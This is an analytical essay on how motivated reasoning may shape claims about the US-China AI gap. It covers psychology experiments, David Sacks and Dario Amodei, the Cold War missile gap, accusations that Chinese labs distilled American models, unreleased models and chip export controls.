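Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. In one task, students chose eight of 16 hidden arguments to read, seeing only each argument's source, such as the National Rifle Association. In another, they rated four arguments for a policy and four against it, which earlier students had found about equally strong. Taber and Lodge told the students to be even-handed.

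The third of the students who knew most about politics chose 70 to 75 percent of their arguments from their own side. They also rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger and spent longer on those they disagreed with, mostly thinking of objections. Unlike Lord and colleagues, Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after the rating task. Among the best-informed students, attitudes to affirmative action became about 27 percent more extreme. Students who knew little or cared little mostly showed no such change.

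This is discouraging for anyone who relies on experts, since AI analysts know and care a lot about their subject. But Taber and Lodge conceded that one could write "skepticism" wherever they had written "bias". Someone who has thought hard about a subject has some reason to trust their own opinion over a new argument from an interest group.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, objected more generally that many experiments change more than what people want to believe. Some describe the same study to everyone but switch its conclusion, so that it pleases some readers and annoys others. Other experiments attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. A switched conclusion, for instance, may also fit better or worse with what a reader already thinks is true.

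A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader with no stake in the answer thinks it 80 percent likely that a policy works. Good studies reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, bad ones do so half the time, and half of all studies are good. If a study finds that the policy works, the probability of that result is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

for a good study and 0.5 for a bad one. The reader should therefore be 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or 60 percent, confident that the study is good. If the same study finds that the policy fails, the figure drops to 34 percent. A reader who thinks it 80 percent likely that the policy doesn't work should give the opposite ratings. The two will look like partisans, though neither cares about the answer.

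The best-known study suggesting that expertise makes motivated reasoning worse has also mostly failed to replicate. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people an easily misread table of results, which was about a skin cream for some and a gun ban for others. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table better than others did. With the gun ban, their skill helped only if the right answer suited their politics, so they were more divided than people who were bad with numbers. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political topics, and found that skill with numbers helped equally whether or not people liked the answer. Of ten earlier replication attempts by other teams, they counted one success, six failures and three mixed results. *Bayesian or biased?* found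 that more analytic people updated to beliefs closer to those of an unbiased Bayesian.

The replication did find some bias, as people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what people already believed about the topic, the gap was 8.1 points. Some of that gap could still come from beliefs that the study's question measured imperfectly.

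Two other designs remove that possibility. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) first asked people for their median guess about a fact, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them the answer was higher or lower. Since each person considered both messages equally likely to be true, neither was evidence about whether the source was truthful. People still trusted the message more when it suited their politics, on topics that included immigration, crime and climate change.

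The other design creates a new allegiance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Tyler Hubeny and colleagues gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Members of Team Spain were then more likely to accept statements favorable to Spain, such as one about Nobel prizes, and members of Team Greece were more likely to accept statements favorable to Greece. Because the teams were random, they should not have differed systematically in what they already knew.

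### Learning which side to argue

Motivated reasoning therefore exists, but that doesn't show how much of it there is when people weigh ordinary news. Little and Nunnari (2025) tested this with real state ballot measures in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* They relied on the principle that someone who reasons correctly from two pieces of information reaches the same conclusion whichever comes first. A person's allegiance can distort how they read an argument only if they know about the allegiance before they read.

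In their first study, 1,500 people learned which party's politicians backed a measure and read an argument for or against it, in random order. An endorsement from a person's own party raised their support for the measure by about 12 percentage points, while a favorable argument raised it by about 5. The order made no difference. People seem to have treated the endorsement as information about the measure, and it did not change how they read the argument.

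In the second study, researchers randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each measure, with a bonus for persuasive writing. Among those who learned their side only after reading the facts, people who argued for a measure ended up about 7 points more favorable to it than people who argued against it. Among those who learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 points. Both groups ended up with the same kind of information and had the same task, so the extra 5 points came from how they had read.

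This is the most relevant experiment for the dispute about China, because many people in that dispute argue for a living. A chip company's lobbyist, for example, knows which side to take before the next Chinese model is released. Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters are. Their results also make advocacy harder to separate from motivated reasoning, since people paid to argue a side came to believe it a little more. A hostile atmosphere may also add to motivated reasoning. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts (2025)* found that people put in an adversarial frame of mind dismissed more of the information they disliked.

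Five points is still far less than the difference between "erased" and "intact". The effect on analysts could be larger, since they may hold their positions for years and the volunteers held theirs for a few minutes, but nobody has measured it.

Little and Nunnari also note that if a person's wishes shaped only their starting opinion, no study design can distinguish them from an honest person with the same opinion, because both will respond to new evidence in the same way.

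### Who gains from which verdict

It would be easier to spot motivated reasoning if each group needed one verdict about China. Few do.

Nvidia seems to gain if people think China has caught up, since export controls then look pointless. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds" behind, according to the PolitiFact fact-check *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026). But Nvidia's shares fell after DeepSeek released its R1 model, because investors concluded that a good model needs few chips. The company does best if people think both that China is close and that chips matter a great deal. These claims are hard to combine, because the more chips matter, the further behind the controls should have kept China.

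American developers can use a close race to argue for opposite policies. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* described chief executives who said they couldn't slow down because China would catch up. Five weeks before K3, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. Developers also have to reassure their investors, who would rather hear that the lead is safe.

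A Chinese founder trying to raise money benefits from talk of parity with the US, while one seeking chips or help from Beijing benefits from talk of a gap. When Z.ai's Tang Jie said that the gap might be widening, he may have been trying to influence such an audience, or he may simply have believed it. Investors in Chinese AI don't always gain from Chinese success, as Z.ai's shareholders found when Moonshot released K3.

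Officials have policies to defend. On 13 January 2026, President Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a tremendous amount". The same day, his administration conditionally allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to China. A large lead makes such a sale look safer. Tuquero rated Trump's claim that the United States was leading "by a lot" half true, because most experts put the lead at a matter of months.

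The media have interests too. Xinhua's reading of R1 as a failure of the export controls suited Beijing, although China Daily has also quoted a Chinese expert on China's weaknesses. Chow (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, the American lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. The article's next sentence disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

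The dispute over chip sales shows how little the verdict settles. Each combination of verdict and policy has a plausible argument behind it:

| | Sell China more chips | Sell China fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| China is close behind | The controls have failed and have helped Huawei | In a close race, every chip counts |
| The United States is well ahead | The lead is large enough to survive the sales | The controls are what keeps the lead large |

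Knowing which policy someone wants from Washington doesn't tell you which conclusion about China they will prefer. David Sacks and Dario Amodei have both described China as a serious rival, but they want opposite policies on chips.

### David Sacks

On 10 June 2025 Sacks, a technology investor by background, told a Washington audience that China was perhaps three to six months behind the US in AI and warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation (Alper 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House then clarified that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

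Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* reported that he also blamed strict export rules for some of Huawei's progress. That September he urged senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips abroad, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

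In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Sacks said that the United States was still in the lead, with better models and chips, though he thought China had the advantage in electricity. Some time before K3, he put the lead at "only six to nine months", in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He concluded that every month mattered, and that a regulator for AI like the one for drugs could make America lose the race.

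The day after K3's release, he called its results "concerning" and complained about bans on new data centers and about proposals for federal agencies to approve models in advance. A week later, after the hacking tests, he called for an end to the panic.

His estimates are less erratic than they look. A country can be in the lead by three to six months, and "six to nine months" fits the eight months that CAISI had measured in the spring. K3 also surprised people who had no policy to defend. But his advice after K3 was, as Axios observed, the same advice he had championed for years, and he told the site that the United States would win if it kept to Trump's approach.

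Sacks argues that America won the internet because companies didn't need permission to innovate, and that other countries won't follow American rules if Americans hold themselves back. If he is right, light regulation is the best policy whether America's lead over China is three months or nine, and he has no reason to change his advice when the estimate changes. But then the length of the lead doesn't support the advice, although he often presents it as if it did. His remark that every month counts would be an argument based on the lead if he said how long a lead would make a month's delay acceptable.

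As an official, Sacks also had a duty to argue for the president's policy. His public statements can't show whether he was only doing that job or had also persuaded himself that the policy was right.

### Dario Amodei

Anthropic gains if its Chinese rivals are short of chips, and Amodei has consistently favored export controls. His January 2025 essay on DeepSeek is the closest counterpart to Sacks's posts about K3. He wrote that people were greatly overstating the threat to American leadership, but that DeepSeek's releases made the controls even more important than they had been a week earlier.

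Some of DeepSeek's chips were models that Washington had not banned, some had shipped before a ban, and some were probably smuggled. Amodei took this mixture as a sign that the controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would have bought only the best chips. He thus treated DeepSeek's release as both a reason to tighten the controls and evidence that they worked.

The two claims don't contradict each other, because one is about how much the export controls matter and the other is about whether they have any effect. Amodei expected that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such systems; otherwise, the United States and its allies might have them alone, at least for a while. He worried about how an authoritarian government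 would use such systems militarily, and denied that he wanted to protect American companies from competition.

But it is hard to see what news about DeepSeek would have led Amodei to recommend looser controls. If the company had owned only the best chips, that would have shown the controls leaked, and he would probably have asked for better enforcement. If it had produced a poor model, he could have credited the controls. As with Sacks, news about the gap seems to do little to support the policy. Amodei's policy depends on the most capable models needing more chips than China can get, a claim that evidence could disprove.

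Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't explain everything either. The law it proposed in June 2026 would apply to its own models, with penalties tied to worldwide revenue. Sacks responded by warning about companies seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers might indeed find such a law easier to obey than small ones would.

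People with no models to sell also support the controls. Feith (2026), a former official who worked on technology at the National Security Council, argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that they are important to preserving American advantages. He may have a record to defend, but he doesn't compete with DeepSeek. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Tuquero that he thought the controls were the only means Washington has to slow China down.

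### The missile gap

An earlier American dispute about a rival's strength has a known answer. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many such missiles the Soviets would deploy. They shared radar tracking of Soviet tests and photographs from U-2 spy planes. The U-2 flights covered only part of the country and stopped after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

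In August 1958 the agencies jointly judged that the Soviets could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. By the National Intelligence Estimate of August 1960, they could no longer agree on one forecast and gave three:

| Forecast of Soviet missiles on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The order matches what each service stood to gain. The Air Force ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force would have justified buying more of them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money.

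Each side also had an argument. The Air Force stressed how many missiles Soviet factories could build and how much territory nobody had photographed, while the Army and the Navy stressed how few launch sites anyone had found. The first Soviet missile was so big that it had to travel by rail, so its launch sites should have been near railway lines, where the U-2s had looked.

Corona, the first American spy satellite, began returning photographs that same August. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviets probably had about half a dozen. The Air Force still dissented and put the number at about 50, a quarter of what it had forecast a year before.

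The services' interests were a poor guide to whose forecast was more accurate. The Army and the Navy had as clear a motive as the Air Force and came much closer to the truth, though they still expected about eight times as many missiles as there were. Ignoring every agency with a stake would have left a reader almost nobody to consult, and averaging the three forecasts would have given 133 missiles.

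Satellites can't photograph how capable a country's AI is, and even if they could, people would still disagree about which abilities to count. The closest equivalent to the Corona spy satellites in this dispute is a held-out test of an open-weight model, which doesn't cover the models that companies keep private.

### Checking an analyst from outside

Outsiders can't observe an analyst's motives, but they can compare what the analyst wrote at different times.

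One way to check for motivated reasoning is to ask whether the analyst said in advance what would count against their view. Sacks at least gave numbers that others could compare with measurements, which is not possible with a phrase like "by a lot". Amodei went further, because his forecast about millions of chips had a date and a consequence. He would have been wrong about something central if a Chinese company matched the best American models in 2026 or 2027 without that many chips. Neither man has said publicly what evidence would make him give up his policy.

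Another check is whether the analyst applies the same standard to welcome and unwelcome evidence. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies that make this comparison, with 4,010 participants in total. Some judged the quality of politically relevant research before they knew its result, and others judged it afterwards. The first group's ratings showed what people thought of the methods alone.

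Readers can check an analyst's old articles in a similar way. If the analyst cited Arena when American models led it, then called it a popularity contest when K3 came first in front-end coding, the analyst probably changed standards because of the result. A new discovery about Arena itself would be a good reason to change. It is normal to doubt surprising results somewhat more, as the calculation about good and bad studies showed, but an analyst should still apply the same rule to both countries. Someone who rejects the scores DeepSeek reports for its own models should be just as wary of the scores OpenAI reports for its own.

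This check requires knowing which evidence an analyst would welcome, which isn't always obvious. K3's success was bad news for the United States but useful to Sacks, who was arguing against regulation. He took the Arena result at face value and, a week later, the hacking results too, though neither measured general ability. Amodei accepted DeepSeek's reported training cost, which was awkward for him, and relied on unconfirmed reports about its chips, which helped his case. Neither man clearly applied a double standard.

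The last check is whether the analyst's prescription has ever changed. Sacks's and Amodei's have not, at least on the questions described here. That alone doesn't show motivated reasoning, because a policy may be right whatever the size of the US-China gap. But someone who defends a policy that way should say which facts it depends on. For Sacks, these would include whether approval rules delay American developers and whether selling chips abroad holds Huawei back. For Amodei, they would include whether a chip shortage limits what Chinese developers can build.

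The missile gap shows why motivated reasoning matters. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, but within weeks of his inauguration his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's administration sped up its missile program anyway, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. People who had justified the buildup by the gap now needed a different argument, and others were available.

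## What public scores leave out: copied capability and unreleased models

Analysts disagree partly because they make different assumptions about two factual questions. One is how much of a Chinese model's ability its developer copied from American models. The other is how far companies' unreleased models are ahead of their released ones.

In the worked example, a strong Chinese release counted as evidence for the American lead only for someone more than 75 percent sure that Chinese developers had gotten their scores mostly by copying. There is now good evidence of some copying, but we don't yet know how much of the models' ability came from it.

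### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible output, a method Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or ChatGPT because the companies don't reveal enough of those probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the word now usually means training on synthetic data. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to predict them. The developer can also have the stronger model write practice problems or grade the student's work.

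The most valuable material is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which American companies now hide or summarize. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports a test by Anthropic in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. That 8.6-point difference is larger than the 7 points that separated GPT-5.5 from DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same benchmark in CAISI's evaluation. It doesn't show the total gain from distillation, which would require the student's score before any copying.

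The student must also be large enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compared DeepSeek's R1 with Qwen models of several sizes that had learned from R1's outputs:

| Model | Parameters active per token | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
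| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation replaces only part of training. A developer still needs a base model, and the best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model learns from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace, and producing those attempts uses most of the computing power. Distilled models also tend to do better on particular benchmarks than in general use, and Epoch AI noted that small ones are often poor at recalling facts.

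A model distilled from another can still surpass it. Lambert pointed out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, in large part because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it well. A company that copies another's model could therefore take the lead, although Lambert thought a Chinese company was unlikely to do so this way.

### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to the legal site Just Security.

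The White House joined in on 23 April, when its science adviser, Kratsios, wrote in a memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic told lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, Lawfare reported. After K3 came out in July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling it from Claude Fable 5, but the security news site CyberScoop noted that he didn't explain how the government knew.

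September brought the most detailed charges. Three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as reported by Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five:

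| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
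| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so daily averages are a better comparison. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If that is true, someone testing a Chinese model through its developer's website or service might have been scoring Claude. Anthropic did not say that this had affected any published benchmark, and testers can rule it out by running the downloaded weights.

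Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and the company has an interest in the result. Its February post argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for export controls. But some evidence comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

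The specific charge that Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable is weaker than the general one. Anthropic released Fable only in June, which left Moonshot at most a few weeks to do it. Anthropic's September report said that Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus. The only attempt to distill Fable that the report described was by Z.ai, which gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results.

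### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge against Moonshot and argued that developers in both countries commonly distill models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the Chinese expert Tian Feng as saying that the American companies were trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven companies in Anthropic's September report. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when the article was published.

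The fullest reply is Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It argues that training on a stronger model's outputs is ordinary practice, and cites two American academic models, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, that learned from GPT models. It accuses Americans of a double standard, pointing to Anthropic, which agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and to the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted it only after developers noticed. It also argues that distillation can't transfer what Chinese developers do best, such as DeepSeek's designs that reduce the computation needed for attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate the words in a text to each other.

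The Cursor comparison is imperfect, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use and Cursor needed no false accounts. But most of the article is about whether distillation is wrong, which doesn't affect what a score means. Even if distillation is legitimate and common, a Chinese model's score could still depend on it. The article's last argument is relevant, because DeepSeek's published designs are its own work and make models cheaper to train and run, so copying can't be the whole explanation for Chinese progress.

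### How much ability copying supplies

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese developers' advances depended "in significant part" on American models, but gave no measurement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic's reports nor the agencies' advisory measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

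In April, Epoch AI independently estimated that distillation could let a company reach similar ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less, which was roughly the disadvantage of many Chinese companies. Part of its evidence was Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's method, so Epoch AI treated a sixfold reduction as the upper limit of distillation's effect in that case. It described its evidence as patchy.

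Lambert was more skeptical. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. Olmo 3's comparable dataset had 20 billion, so he thought their data was enough to improve a model meaningfully, but not crucial. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. The later counts weaken that part of his argument, since DeepSeek exceeded that number every few hours in July, but they don't affect his view of V4, which came out in April.

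Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reported that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had forbidden researchers to distill rival models and had accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distillation. ByteDance made the Chinese model in Stanford's 2.7 percent comparison, so if the ban held, a Chinese company could get that close without copying, at least on Arena. Moonshot and Z.ai have much less money than ByteDance and might not be able to do the same.

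DeepSeek's own researchers judged that they were three to six months behind and could fall nine months behind without distillation. Amodei's rule of thumb that the cost of a given ability falls fourfold each year allows a comparison with Epoch AI's estimate. Under that rule, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 20 months to match the leader's current model. If distillation cut the cost fivefold, the wait would be six months. The extra three to six months that DeepSeek's researchers feared imply that distillation cuts the cost by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The rule of thumb is a guess, and a company's researchers may underestimate how much they gain from copying a rival, but their figure suggests that copying saves DeepSeek months rather than years.

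### Kimi K3's weak hacking results

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argued that K3's poor scores on British and American hacking tests point to distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of hacking to learn from. Its model could then match American models on general tests and fall far behind on hacking, as K3 did.

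The argument is plausible, but the scores would look much the same if Moonshot had put more effort into programming than into hacking. A company that was some months behind for any reason would also look worst on the hardest tasks. Anthropic's own research also counts against the argument. The company said in its September report that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about them. If so, training on Claude should have improved K3's hacking too.

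The evidence from two later models is mixed. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai collected answers to hacking problems from another American company's best model. Anthropic then warned that GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking, Ruberry reported. This fits the idea that K3 lacked the right examples. But Moonshot's October model matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, and Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempt to distill Mythos, which the public can't use. Moonshot may have learned from other American models, but it probably didn't need to copy Mythos 5.

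K3's weak hacking scores are therefore only slight evidence that Moonshot relied on distillation.

### What follows if Chinese developers copied

If a Chinese developer gets most of its models' ability by copying American ones, it will usually remain a follower, because it has to wait for an American release before it can collect the data and train. Its public score then overstates what it could do alone, and it would fall behind quickly if it lost access to the American models.

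If copying mainly saves time and money, the developer could have reached the same score later without help. Cutting off access would then gain the United States a few months. The American lead would also be worth less than it looks, because American companies would be spending billions on advantages that a competent rival could soon reproduce for much less.

Some of that commercial loss occurs in both cases. A customer who chooses K3 because it is cheaper doesn't care where its abilities came from, so as long as copying continues, it reduces what American companies earn from their lead.

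The evidence from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot's October model favors the view that copying mainly saves time, at least for the strongest companies. But a reported ban, an internal estimate and one set of tests are not decisive.

A better test of how much Chinese models depend on copying has begun. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. If copying supplies most of the models' ability, those that Chinese companies train after this should fall further behind. If it mainly saves time, the lag should grow by a few months and then stop growing.

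Several things could make the test unreliable. Companies can keep using data they have already collected, and they can switch to less protected American models, as Z.ai did when it gave up on Fable. The new licensing rule on overseas chips took effect five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so either could explain a slowdown. The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is an early sign that the defenses matter, but it involves only one model.

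Comparing ByteDance with its rivals can help separate the effects of copying and chips. The chip rule could affect all of them, but the defenses against distillation should not affect ByteDance if it has kept its ban. If the companies that Anthropic accused fall behind ByteDance in 2027, copying probably mattered a lot. If they all slow down together, chips are the more likely explanation. A developer could test this more directly by training the same base model with and without outputs from American models and publishing both scores on a held-out test.

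### Models that the public can't use

Public scores also leave out models that companies have built but not released. At a Tsinghua University conference in January 2026, Tang Jie of Z.ai cited these models as his reason for thinking the gap might be widening. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported his argument that Chinese developers had published many of their best systems while American companies kept their strongest models private, so comparisons of public models were misleading.

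Tang could not test those private models, and Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cited an analyst who suspected that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. But by the end of the year it was clear that such models existed. On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a famous question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model had found the argument. Three days later, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

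These results show that the private models are very capable, but not how many months ahead of the public ones they are. Any company that tests a model before release will have a better model than its customers do.

Restricting access to a model can also hide less capability than it seems to. Fable 5, the public version of the restricted Mythos 5, has safeguards that send some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In early data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus, and in those Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. The public model therefore effectively matched Mythos for most work, but not in areas such as hacking and biology. The gap that British and American testers measured in July, with safeguards off, included hacking ability that ordinary customers could not use.

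There is less evidence about whether Chinese companies hold models back. They have reasons to release quickly, since free models win them users abroad and they face many domestic rivals. Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the same conference that meeting daily demand took up most of his side's computing power, which leaves less for models kept in-house. Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, but customers can still test a model released that way, so its quality isn't hidden. Every developer takes at least a short time to release a finished model, and Chinese companies could be holding back more than this delay accounts for.

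### How the public gap can mislead

Suppose that the best model inside any Chinese company today is as good as the best one inside any American company seven months ago. The internal lag is seven months. If each country's companies release their models after a steady delay, the lag between public models is

public lag = internal lag − American release delay + Chinese release delay

A longer American delay makes the public lag shorter, because Chinese models are being compared with older American ones. The numbers below are illustrative.

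| Months | Internal lag | American delay | Chinese delay | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| American companies wait longer | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Chinese companies wait longer | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

In the second row, the actual US lead has grown by two months, but the public figures show it shrinking by one. In the third row, the lead has shrunk by two months, but the public figures show it growing by one.

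American companies may now be delaying new models for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pausing releases shortens the public lag without changing what Anthropic has internally. Delaying training could also reduce the internal lead if Chinese companies don't slow down too. If every American company stopped releasing models, Chinese models would eventually match the public frontier, and the measured lag would fall to zero however good the private American models were.

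Public scores show the lag between released models, which matters to customers because they can only buy what companies release. But a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and Epoch AI expected this advantage to become important within a few years. Holding back a model also keeps rivals from distilling it, so an American company that does this may look less far ahead in public scores while becoming harder to catch up with.

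To measure the internal lag, analysts would need to know how long each side uses a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic gave selected customers Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5, from the same family, to the public in June. That is a delay of about two months, plus however long Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview before April. Companies could publish the date their staff first used each model, and Chinese developers could include it in the technical reports that many of them already publish.

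A government testing body could check these dates by giving the same held-out problems to unreleased models and, later, to public ones. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute could do this for American companies that agreed to it. To compare release delays between the two countries, they would also need Chinese companies to let them test models before release.

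## Do chip limits hold Chinese developers back?

Export controls are Washington's main tool for slowing Chinese AI. Whether they work is the disputed question that matters most for policy. Their effect is the difference between two lags:

effect of the controls = lag with the controls − lag without them

Analysts can estimate the first. Chris McGuire put it at about seven months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Nobody can observe the second, because there is no other China that could buy any chips it wanted. Each side fills in the missing number from what it already believes, as in these illustrative cases:

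| Belief about China without the controls | Lag without them | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| It would have drawn level | 0 months | The American lead is 7 months longer |
| Other weaknesses would have held it back equally | 7 months | None |
| Plentiful chips would have made its engineers wasteful | 10 months | The American lead is 3 months shorter |

A strong Chinese model is consistent with opposing views of the chip limits. Some analysts think the model would have been even stronger with more chips, while others think the controls have backfired.

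The two sides also compare the controls with different alternatives. When Villasenor suggested after R1 that the controls might be speeding China up, he was comparing them with no controls. McGuire compared them with controls that have no loopholes, which he thought would give the United States a lead "measured in years, not months". Both could be right, since controls with loopholes might do little except push Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently, while controls without them might keep those companies from training the largest models.

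### How much computing each side has

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. It also estimated that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train R1, and guessed that OpenAI used ten times as many to train o1, which R1 nearly matched.

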